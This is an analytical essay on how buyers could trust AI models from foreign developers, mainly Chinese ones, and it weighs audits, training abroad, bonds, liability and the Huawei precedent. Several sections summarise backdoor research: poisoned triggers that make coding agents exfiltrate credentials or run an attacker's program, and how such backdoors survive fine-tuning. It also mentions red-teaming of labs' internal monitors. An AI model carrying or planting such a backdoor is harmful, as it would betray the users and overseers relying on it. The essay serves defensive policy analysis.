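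For a Chinese developer and an American buyer, that doubt may be much larger. The US government is unlikely to trust a Chinese auditor, while the developer may fear that an American one will pass its secrets to competitors or to Washington. Even an honest auditor could have those secrets stolen. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and probed its systems in 2026, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

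As a compromise, buyers could choose from auditors in several countries, and developers could pay into a common fund. Brundage and colleagues propose similar safeguards, including standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, a waiting period before auditors can join companies they have audited, and a government-approved body to oversee auditors. But a body approved only by the US government would do little to reassure a European ministry that distrusts American models.

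### Outside reviews that foreign developers have accepted

DeepSeek submitted a paper on its R1 model to *Nature*, which published it in September 2025 after review by eight outside experts. In response to their comments, DeepSeek added details about the model's training data and safety. It also told them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Peer reviewers assess a manuscript without access to the company's computers, so they could not verify this directly. The review also did not include a search for backdoors.

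Government institutes have also tested Chinese models, but they did not need an invitation from the developers. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of three DeepSeek models, run on its own machines. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. This is a serious weakness, but it is not evidence of sabotage. The center tested released weights and had no access to DeepSeek's records.

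Some foreign developers have made promises about outside evaluation. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), for example, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. Signatories agreed to consider evaluations by independent experts and by their home governments "as appropriate". An evaluation by the home government would do little to reassure a buyer that distrusts that government.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring independent outside evaluation of the most capable models in many cases. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral had signed it by August 2025, but no major Chinese developer had. The code names four risks that signatories must assess (chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation), but deliberate sabotage by the developer is not one of them.

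The developers that have opened up most to outside auditors are American, which makes them foreign to a European ministry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside those companies could act against their developers' wishes. METR staff have also spent three weeks at a time attacking the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI, and found new vulnerabilities at both. These reviews address the risk that AI acts against its developer, but a buyer that distrusts the developer needs an auditor to investigate whether the developer itself is acting in bad faith. No Chinese AI developer is known to have accepted an audit of that kind, although Huawei let a British evaluation centre inspect its network equipment for years.

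## Training the model in another country

An auditor can trust a developer's records more if someone else holds them. A developer could arrange this by training its model in a country that buyers trust more than its own. But companies use "hosted abroad" to describe several arrangements, and the most common one doesn't reduce the risk of backdoors.

### Four arrangements under one name

Many Western companies run finished Chinese models on American servers. Quartz reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer DeepSeek and Moonshot models through their clouds, and that Amazon says it does not share customers' data with the models' developers. TikTok made a similar promise when it moved American users' data to Oracle's servers. Running a model on American servers keeps the data away from its developer, but any backdoor is already in the weights when they arrive.

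In 2026, the Swedish Defence Research Agency examined whether public bodies could trust DeepSeek. According to the Taipei Times, it found no technical backdoors and concluded that government could use the models after a local security analysis and some modification. It did not recommend DeepSeek's own website or app for government work. This advice addresses the risk to data well, but a search that finds no backdoor is weak evidence that none exists.

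A foreign company can also fine-tune the model, or the developer can pretrain it in a rented data centre abroad or move its headquarters.

| Arrangement | Who controls the machines | Who controls the data and code | Whose staff do the work | What becomes harder for a saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a finished model abroad | A foreign host | The developer | The developer's, at home | Reading users' data |
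| Fine-tuning by a foreign company | That company | That company, for the last stage only | That company's | Poisoning the last stage, or keeping an earlier backdoor working |
| Pretraining in a foreign data centre | A foreign landlord | The developer | The developer's, often working remotely | Falsifying records, if the landlord keeps copies |
| Moving the company | The company or a local landlord | The company, under local law | A mixture of old and local staff | Keeping the secret from local staff and avoiding local courts |

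If the developer fine-tunes the model itself in a rented data centre, it still controls everything except the machines, so buyers gain much less assurance than if an independent company did the fine-tuning.

### What a host country could add

Checking a training run by replaying some of its steps requires checkpoints, and a developer that holds the only copies can withhold any that would count against it. The operator of a foreign data centre could copy every log and checkpoint during training, and record the fingerprint of the finished weights before they left the site. This would work only if post-training took place there too.

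Foreign custody also strengthens attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of the code and data it processed. Some attacks that extract a chip's signing key, such as TEE.Fail, require physical access to the server, which an independent operator can deny. Other attacks have needed only software, and foreign custody does less to stop them.

Inspectors in the host country could visit without notice, copy disks and compare the number of chips in use with the training the developer had declared. A court there could question the company's local staff, seize its servers and order it to preserve evidence. An inspector going to Beijing, by contrast, needs a visa from the Chinese government, which can also limit what she takes home.

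An ordinary data-centre operator provides none of this. It supplies chips, power and cooling, and its customers expect privacy. The developer would have to agree to let the operator keep records, and buyers would have to trust the operator. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Buyers would have little reason to trust the logs of an operator that was willing to evade export rules for a customer.

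Governments could approve suitable sites in advance. The United States began a similar scheme in 2024, pre-approving foreign data centres to receive American chips if they met standards for physical and computer security, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains. Those standards protect the chips and AI systems from outsiders. A scheme for buyers of foreign AI would also need to protect the training records from the developer renting the site.

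### What a developer can carry in

In March 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data. They rented about 300 Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data centre, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Asia Times. The trip apparently broke no law. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's government was looking into the matter.

The machines were in Malaysia, but the data came from China, and nobody in Malaysia could see how the company had prepared it. The 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek trained V3 on would take up roughly 60 terabytes as text, which fits on a few drives. The 250 poisoned documents that created a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues would take up less than two megabytes. A saboteur could therefore hide a small amount of poisoned data in a very large legitimate shipment.

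The developer could also bring in training code that rewards unsafe answers when a trigger appears. An operator that kept complete records would have copies of the poisoned data and code, but someone would still have to recognise them as poisoned. And if the parent company stays in China, its managers remain subject to Chinese law wherever the servers are.

### Why Chinese companies train in South-East Asia

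Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres to access Nvidia's chips, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Reuters adds that Chinese companies lease these centres from the non-Chinese companies that own and operate them, and that the practice grew after Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. A Singapore operator quoted in OODA Loop's article of the same title called the region an obvious choice because cutting-edge models need the best chips and the arrangement was legal.

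Saboteurs have as much reason as honest developers to train abroad for access to good chips. If 60% of each group did so, a buyer who thought a developer had a 2% chance of being a saboteur should still think so after learning that it trained its model in Malaysia. The location would be informative only if the developer had also given up control of something, such as its logs.

Training abroad has recently become harder. Under a US rule in force since 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to export advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, which would take five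 months to complete a training run like V3's. If each of the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight H100s, their combined performance would be about three times the threshold.

Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with US headquarters are exempt from this export rule if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

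The rule applies to any customer whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a similar test has applied to direct chip exports since November 2023. The new rule extends that test to chip rentals.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's aim as preventing companies from getting around existing limits on chip exports. The rule may also make training abroad a more credible signal to buyers. If training abroad no longer gives a developer access to better chips, one that still does it and opens its records is probably trying to reassure buyers. But a Chinese developer would now need US government permission to do this with a large number of American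 chips.

### Manus moves to Singapore

The start-up behind Manus, an AI agent launched in March 2025, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. That summer it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Before the move, the US Treasury reportedly questioned the American investment firm Benchmark about its stake in Manus, under rules that restrict American funding of Chinese AI.

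Meta bought Manus in late December for about $2 billion, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). The US government allowed the purchase, but China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January that it would review it. In March, Chinese authorities summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then stopped them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026) reports that both men had been based in Singapore and had moved much of their personal wealth there.

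On 27 April, China's main economic planning agency ordered Meta and Manus to cancel their deal, which Meta had said was lawful. By June, Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By September, it was independent again under its original founders (TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026)).

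The Manus case shows that a home government can keep power over a company's founders after the company has left the country. A government that can detain founders to undo a sale could also press them to alter a model. The case does not show whether moving makes a model more trustworthy, because nobody had accused Manus of sabotage and its agent relied on other companies' models.

According to Fortune (2026), Chinese founders who stay at home lose access to American money and chips, while those who move invite scrutiny from Beijing, so some may start their companies abroad. Such a company would have fewer offices and staff in China that Beijing could pressure, although its founders might still have families there.

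### Retraining by the buyer's side

A buyer can also take a Chinese base model and do the later training itself, or buy from a company that has. Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 under a licence, with more pretraining, a short round of fine-tuning and extensive reinforcement learning. Cognition, a San Francisco company that sells coding tools to banks and government agencies, made SWE-1.7 by post-training Kimi K2.7 itself. According to the Taipei Times, SWE-1.7 did about as well as leading American models in Cognition's tests for propaganda and insecure code.

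These companies have no reason to sabotage their own products, and Moonshot cannot choose the data they add in training. A backdoor already in Kimi would have to survive that training.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this on three Qwen coding models. They trained the models to send a file of login details to an outside server whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. Then, acting as an unsuspecting buyer, they trained the models further on ordinary programming tasks, using fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. They also tested a version of the backdoor designed to survive the buyer's training by someone who knew what kind of work the buyer did but had not seen its data. The table shows how often the trigger worked.

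| Model size (weights) | Before the buyer's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Version designed to survive, after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor's effect, and reinforcement learning reduced the rest only slightly. Even a weakened backdoor can be useful to a saboteur, because a coding agent may come across the trigger many times. If the backdoor works 7% of the time, it has a 52% chance of working at least once in ten independent encounters. If it works 20% of the time, the chance is 89%.

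However, planting the backdoor in the largest model cut the number of programming problems it solved from 101 out of 300 to 20, so a buyer who tested the model would probably have rejected it.

Backdoors planted during pretraining can avoid this problem. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then gave them clean post-training. The trigger, an ordinary-looking file path containing the word "anthropic", made the model run a command that would download and execute an attacker's program. After post-training, the largest model (4 billion weights) did this at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test prompts, which implies a success rate of at least 8% per try. The smallest model (600 million weights) did so for only 13.1% of prompts. General tests did not reveal the backdoor,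 since the poisoned 4-billion-weight models scored 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. A much rarer trigger, a string of unusual characters, worked for only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model.

Repeated fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effect after several rounds of fine-tuning, while one designed to persist kept more than 99%.

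All these models are far smaller than Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights. Anysphere also did extra pretraining, which Zhan and colleagues left out and which might weaken a backdoor further. Retraining is therefore a useful precaution, but nobody has measured how well it works at this scale. If 2% of base models were sabotaged and retraining completely disabled 80% of the backdoors, 0.4% of the retrained models would still be dangerous, twice what the bank in the earlier example could accept.

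### Which costs fall on the saboteur

Training a model abroad costs a saboteur about as much in rent and travel as it costs an honest developer, but the saboteur takes a greater risk. The data center's operator keeps records, local courts can seize the developer's property, and local engineers might notice the sabotage and have no reason to fear the developer's home government. A saboteur could bring only trusted staff, but inspectors could then ask why no local employee had access to the post-training data.

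Suppose that, in the earlier example, relocating costs $10 million, the developer keeps $100 million of property in the host country, and a court would seize all of it if it found sabotage. The penalty for exposure would rise from $50 million to $150 million. If independent records raised the detection probability to 40%, a saboteur with $100 million to gain would expect to lose $10 million by relocating. An honest developer with $30 million to gain and a 5% risk of a false alarm would expect to gain $11 million, so relocating would distinguish the two.

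That 40% is a guess, and it would be too high if the saboteur hid the poison in its declared data. At 15%, the figure assumed earlier for a fully published corpus, the saboteur would expect to gain $52.5 million.

Beijing could obstruct an honest developer trying to escape its influence but let a company secretly working for it leave. If the obstruction cost the honest developer another $15 million, it would lose $4 million by moving and would stay at home. With a detection probability of 15%, only saboteurs would then relocate, so buyers should treat a move as a warning. An honest developer might provoke less opposition by keeping its headquarters at home and moving only the training and its records abroad.

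## Bonds, liability and the power of the home government

A developer that moves abroad puts its property within reach of foreign courts. It can also put money at risk without moving, by depositing a bond, giving customers a warranty, taking out insurance or funding a subsidiary in the buyer's country. These arrangements cost an honest developer fairly little unless someone accuses it of sabotage.

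### A bond the developer loses if sabotage comes to light

The developer posts a bond by paying a sum into an escrow account controlled by a bank that both sides accept. The bank returns the money after, say, five years, unless a judge both sides have agreed on finds that the developer planted a backdoor.

In the earlier example, a saboteur stands to gain $100 million, the signal costs $10 million to send, and exposure costs a further $50 million. A bond of D million dollars raises the cost of exposure to 50 + D. The bond then deters the saboteur if

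D > 90/p − 150,

where p is the detection probability. If p is only 0.2, the loss on exposure has to rise from $50 million to $350 million, which takes a bond of $300 million. An honest developer with $30 million to gain and a 5% chance of a false alarm can then expect 0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 350 − 10, or just $1 million. Above a false-alarm rate of about 5.3%, it will withdraw.

| Detection probability | Bond needed | Highest false-alarm rate an honest developer would accept |
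|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | None | 25% |
| 0.4 | $75 million | 12.9% |
| 0.2 | $300 million | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | $750 million | 2.4% |
| 0.05 | $1,650 million | 1.2% |

A bond deters sabotage only if investigators can detect it, and a larger bond increases what a falsely accused honest developer loses as well as what an exposed saboteur loses. In the last three rows, investigators have to be roughly four times as likely to expose a saboteur as to accuse an honest developer, and increasing the bond does not improve that ratio.

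Locking money away also has a cost. If the escrow account earned two percentage points a year less than the developer could earn elsewhere, a $300 million bond would cost $6 million a year, wiping out the honest developer's $1 million. Large companies could bear this cost more easily. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, mentions a report that DeepSeek had just raised $15 billion. A university or small start-up could be just as honest but unable to post the bond.

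The contract could improve detection by promising part of a forfeited bond to whoever finds the backdoor. If the reward attracted enough researchers to raise the detection probability from 0.2 to 0.3, the necessary bond would fall from $300 million to $150 million. The reward would also attract weak accusations, so claimants might have to pay the costs of a failed claim.

### Warranties, insurance and local assets

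A bond is a fixed sum, whereas a warranty promises to compensate each customer. Grossman observed that a warranty costs the seller of a bad product more than the seller of a good one. It also reduces what the buyer can lose. For the bank with $500 million at stake, a warranty that always paid $400 million would raise the tolerable chance of sabotage from 0.2% to about 1%. But if the bank could trace and prove only one case of sabotage in five, the warranty would pay an average of $80 million per case, and the tolerable chance would rise only to 0.24%.

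A developer could not safely offer a warranty against backdoors to everyone who downloads a free model, but it could give away the weights and sell the warranty to registered customers, with a cap on the total payout. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI made a comparable promise in 2023, when they began offering to defend paying customers against copyright claims over their models' output. The warranty should leave part of any loss with the buyer, who would otherwise have less reason to check the model's code.

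Insurance brings in a company with its own money at stake. An insurer that charged $500,000 a year for $500 million of cover would be betting that the chance of a payout was below 0.1% a year. Buyers could treat a low premium as an expert opinion, though the insurer might simply expect nobody to trace a loss to the model. The policy must also leave the penalty with the developer. Insurers usually refuse to cover a policyholder's deliberate wrongdoing. A surety bond is better suited because the issuer pays the victim and then recovers the money from the developer.

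A buyer's own insurance may not cover the worst losses from a backdoor planted for a government. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude the most serious losses from state-backed attacks.

A subsidiary in the buyer's country gives a court something to seize. Without one, collecting money can take years. American homeowners began suing over defective Chinese plasterboard in 2009. In 2014 a federal judge held one manufacturer, Taishan Gypsum, in contempt for failing to take part in the proceedings, and barred it and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it did. In 2019 Taishan agreed to pay $248 million. A delay of ten years would hardly deter a saboteur that needs its backdoor for only two. The subsidiary must keep assets of its own, though, because a parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts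 and could withdraw the money before a claim arrived. A guarantee from the parent would help only if courts could reach the parent too.

### What licences and liability laws offer now

Current licences include none of this. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and Alibaba released the open Qwen 3 models under Apache 2.0. Both licences provide the material "as is", without warranty, and disclaim liability for damage. OpenAI also chose Apache 2.0 for its open-weight models in 2025, so a buyer cannot judge a developer's honesty from these terms. The Apache licence lets a developer offer a separate warranty and charge for it. Its disclaimer of liability also does not apply where the law requires liability, such as for deliberate acts, so someone who could prove sabotage might still win damages.

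American bills would make some claims easier. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Under either proposal, a bank's customers might have a clearer claim than the bank that chose the model. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That could help victims of a backdoor, who might be able to show that a developer was careless with its data even if they could not show that it meant harm.

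None of these proposals is law. In Europe, the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive left a gap, which the legislator Brando Benifei discusses with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. The EU's revised product liability rules cover products, including software, put on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate individuals and would not pay for a bank's own losses. A law that applies to every developer raises the penalty for all of them, so an honest developer can distinguish itself only by accepting more liability than the law requires or by making its assets easier to seize.

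### Deciding whether a backdoor was deliberate

Each of these arrangements needs someone to decide when the money is due. A Chinese developer might expect an American jury to be hostile, and an American buyer would not accept a Chinese court. They could agree on arbitrators from a third country, advised by technical experts, and tell the escrow bank to follow the arbitrators' decision. The buyer would then not need to enforce a judgment in China.

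The contract has to define what counts as sabotage. If the developer promises that it planted no backdoor, the buyer has to prove intent, whereas if it promises that the model contains no backdoor, the buyer only has to demonstrate the hidden behaviour. The second promise is easier to enforce but riskier for an honest developer, because outsiders may have poisoned its data. If the developer faced a 4% chance of a mistaken finding and a further 2% chance that someone would discover an outsider's backdoor, its total risk of forfeiting the $300 million bond would be 6%, which is above the 5.3% at which it would refuse to post the bond.

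A looser definition that counted any unexplained difference between clients would be worse still, because Alibaba might lose its bond over the security gaps that Hirundo measured in Qwen3-Coder's code, even if they were accidental. The arbitrators should at least require a specific trigger that other laboratories can reproduce, and harmful behaviour that disappears without it. Even this would not prove intent, since one of the altered models in Jane Street's contest changed how it handled passwords when greeted with "Hello."

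One solution is to make the developer explain the backdoor once the buyer has demonstrated it. The developer would open its sealed training records to the arbitrators and lose the bond if it refused or if the records failed a replay. An honest developer could use the records to show that the poisoned documents came from a public website. The arbitrators would still have to judge who wrote the documents, because a dishonest developer could have planted them there.

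Disputes about state involvement can last for years. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which Western governments attributed to Russia, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, some of which refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. An appeal court in New Jersey ruled for Merck in 2023, and the last insurers settled in 2024. A bond contract should therefore require proof only of what the developer did, not of which government was responsible.

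### When the state repays the bond

A government that orders sabotage can also promise to cover the developer's losses. No bond deters a saboteur that is sure of full repayment. With a detection probability of 0.2, it faces only the original $50 million penalty, and its expected gain is $60 million. If the saboteur expects the state to repay half, the bond must rise from $300 million to $600 million to deter it. If it expects 90%, the bond must be $3 billion. An honest developer has nobody to repay it, so it would post that much only if the chance of a false alarm was below about 0.65%.

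If the state repaid a developer for a penalty, buyers could rarely detect it. The repayment could be a cheap loan, a tax break or an inflated government contract, all of which many honest companies also receive. It would be harder to hide if foreign investors or a foreign surety company had put up the money for the bond, because the state would have to compensate people outside its control or leave them with a loss. Some penalties are also hard to offset with money. Buyers could agree in advance to drop all of a developer's models if sabotage were found, and the executives who signed the warranty could face prosecution if they travelled abroad.

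The home government weakens a bond when it threatens the company, even if it doesn't reimburse the company for forfeiting the bond. If refusing a government order would cost the company $30 million, the bond would have to rise from $300 million to $450 million before refusal became the better choice.

The buyer's government is also a risk, because Washington might freeze the account in an unrelated trade dispute. A 1% chance of losing the $300 million that way would cost an honest developer $3 million on average, three times what it expected to gain from posting the bond. An account in a country outside the dispute would reduce this risk.

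### Promises that depend on a government's permission

A company cannot guarantee that its government will let it keep its promises. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about whether the law could oblige a company to plant a backdoor, but a foreign buyer can hardly count on a Chinese court siding with the company.

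The home government can also stop an honest developer from proving its innocence. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval, so training records that would clear a developer might never reach the court. For years, Chinese authorities also kept American regulators from fully inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. They agreed to inspections in 2022, after Congress passed a law that could have removed those companies from American exchanges. This precedent suggests that Beijing, which would make the decision for the developer, may allow audits when refusal would shut its companies out of an important market.

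American developers depend on their government too. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require them to get official approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A European ministry could reasonably ask what conditions might come with that approval.

CSET suggests that commitments are more credible when public and private leaders send compatible messages. A government could publicly promise never to order changes to its companies' models, but outsiders would have little reason to believe the promise without inspections or a penalty they could impose.

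### Beijing's rules for open models in 2026

China's policy on open-weight models shows how a government can support openness and still keep the power to end it. In May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control at a roundtable convened by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court. Developers would register ordinary open-source technology, submit frontier technology to export controls and a security assessment, and in principle not release technology that bears on national security. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining this approach to the public by late July.

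China's commerce ministry had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about limiting overseas transfers of important training data and foreign downloads of their weights, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Foreign customers would still have been able to use the models as a service.

On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies banned or restricted from export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that exporters had to register certain transfers from that day and that the public could comment on the draft until 15 November. According to the CCTV-affiliated account quoted by Stan, a large model meets the draft's threshold if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's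 ten most capable models. The draft would ban the export of models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", whatever their size.

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is over the size threshold, but the draft exempts technology that is already public. New open releases would qualify for an almost automatic licence, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), the state news agency Xinhua's report on the ministry's briefing. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and received permission for open releases, according to the account that Stan quotes. So far, then, Beijing has monitored open releases but not stopped them.

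It has strong reasons to continue. Cheung and Wang argue that open models help China make up for its shortage of computing power, give its chipmakers software to optimise for, and spread Chinese technology in a form that current American law cannot easily block. They also quote Li Zixuan of Zhipu, who told ChinaTalk that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API", which gives access to a model through the company's own servers.

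But Beijing has not made a permanent choice. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping also called for security and control when he endorsed openness in July. Webster thinks the government could certainly stop a release, by legal or other means, and that dangerous hacking abilities might persuade it to. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted by Shen (2026) in the South China Morning Post, likewise expects that China may come to consider the open release of leading models too dangerous. The ministry has said it will keep adjusting the list, according to ifeng's transcript of its answers to reporters, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

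The draft could also obstruct signals stronger than the release of weights. A developer that wanted to publish its corpus would first have to be sure that none of it counted as core or important data. For restricted models, the ministry's test is whether technology moves out of China, which could cover sending checkpoints to a foreign auditor. The ministry's open-ended list of transfers that qualify for easy licensing includes open releases, joint research and Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad, but does not mention audits. The controls do not cover access through a developer's servers, so a Chinese developer can offer this form of access most freely, although it lets buyers inspect the least.

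### The next release

Even excellent evidence that one model is safe leaves doubt about the next. Suppose an audit and a bond bring the estimated chance that a release is sabotaged down to 0.2%, the most the bank will accept. Suppose also that before each new release there is a 1% chance that the government forces the developer to plant a backdoor. Without new evidence, the chance of sabotage is about 1.2% for the next release and 5.1% for the fifth new one. Even a perfect record cannot bring the chance for the next release below 1%, because the government could still force a backdoor into it.

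The developer therefore needs to renew its signals with each release, providing a new sealed training record, audit and warranty, all tied to the fingerprint of one file. To bring the chance of sabotage back from 1.2% to 0.2%, honest developers would have to be about six times as likely as saboteurs to send the new signals. A good record lowers this requirement somewhat, since a developer that starts with a 2% chance of being a saboteur would need a tenfold difference to reach the same level.

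Separate bonds for every release would soon become expensive. A developer that released four models a year and posted a $300 million bond for each, held for three years, would have $3.6 billion tied up. A single bond covering all its models would cost much less, but a developer that sabotaged one model would already have put the whole bond at risk, so it would have less to lose by sabotaging the others.

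When developers have to renew their signals, buyers can also learn something from one that stops. Suppose 95% of developers free of government pressure renew their signals, compared with 30% of those under orders to sabotage. If 1% of all developers are under such orders, they make up about 12% of those that stop. A buyer should then be suspicious of a developer that opens its records for five releases and closes them for the sixth. But if Beijing banned foreign audits for every company, honest developers and saboteurs would stop together, and buyers could infer nothing from the interruption. They could keep using the last version that came with good evidence, but they would fall behind competitors that adopt newer models.

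## What happened when Huawei, Kaspersky and TikTok opened themselves to inspection

Companies that foreign governments distrusted have already tried several of these signals for products other than AI models. Huawei let British inspectors read the source code of its network equipment. The Russian company Kaspersky offered similar reviews of its antivirus software and moved much of its data processing to Switzerland. TikTok created a separate American subsidiary and had the US company Oracle check its code. Britain later ordered Huawei out of its 5G networks, and the United States banned Kaspersky's software and forced the sale of TikTok's American business. Neither government published evidence that an inspector had found a deliberate backdoor.

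### Huawei's evaluation centre in Banbury

Huawei opened its Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its annual budget, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, chose which products it examined. The staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the work, with the head of the NCSC as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy.

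According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, the centre had 39 employees at the end of 2019 and completed 42 product evaluations that year. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, the total would be about $8 million, which Huawei could easily afford. Huawei took a bigger risk by letting the centre tell customers about flaws in Huawei's products. The centre sent its findings to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. In 2019 it delayed giving Huawei the full details of one serious problem so that Britain could protect its networks first. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering with the centre, and found only minor lapses.

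The centre's hardest technical problem was to show that the code it read was the code in use. A build process turns the source code that programmers write into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. If inspectors cannot match the two, a saboteur can show them clean source code and ship something else. HCSEC first tried to match them in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's staff had sent only the code for features that British companies had bought. Huawei promised the complete code in December 2016 and seems to have supplied it from 2017. The centre had matched one product by the end of 2018 and eight product builds by the end of 2019. Each match was still a special project, so the NCSC doubted that Huawei would continue the work. Huawei had also supplied four phone companies with five versions of its 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each version.

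The inspectors' confidence fell as they learned more. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board's 2016 annual report concluded that the arrangement had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. Its 2018 report offered only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage those risks in the long term, and the board repeated that judgement in 2020. The inspectors had found default passwords, outdated components and basic programming errors. The NCSC suspected that some developers were hiding bad code instead of fixing it, but it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

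Huawei responded in 2018 by pledging $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering. The NCSC replied that it had no evidence that this was more than a proposed budget for unspecified activities. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* recorded that Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, but found no overall improvement in the quality of its software.

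### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

In January 2020 Britain decided to limit Huawei's role without excluding it. The NCSC (2020) classed the company as a "high risk vendor", citing its poor engineering, its large market share, Chinese cyberattacks on Britain, US sanctions, and a Chinese law under which Beijing could order it to harm British interests. Phone companies were to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of their networks and use it for no more than 35% of the rest of their 5G equipment. They could use a high-risk vendor only if the NCSC had designed and supervised a plan to reduce the risk. Huawei was the only such vendor with a plan, and HCSEC was central to it. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC had already advised against using any equipment from ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, because it judged that nothing could reduce the risk enough.

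Four months later, the United States tightened its sanctions to stop Huawei from obtaining chips made with American technology. The NCSC said Huawei might be unable to send HCSEC the designs and binaries it needed for inspection, because HCSEC belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was also under sanctions. It also said that Huawei would have to redesign its equipment using unfamiliar chips and tools, and that the inspectors might never gain confidence in the result.

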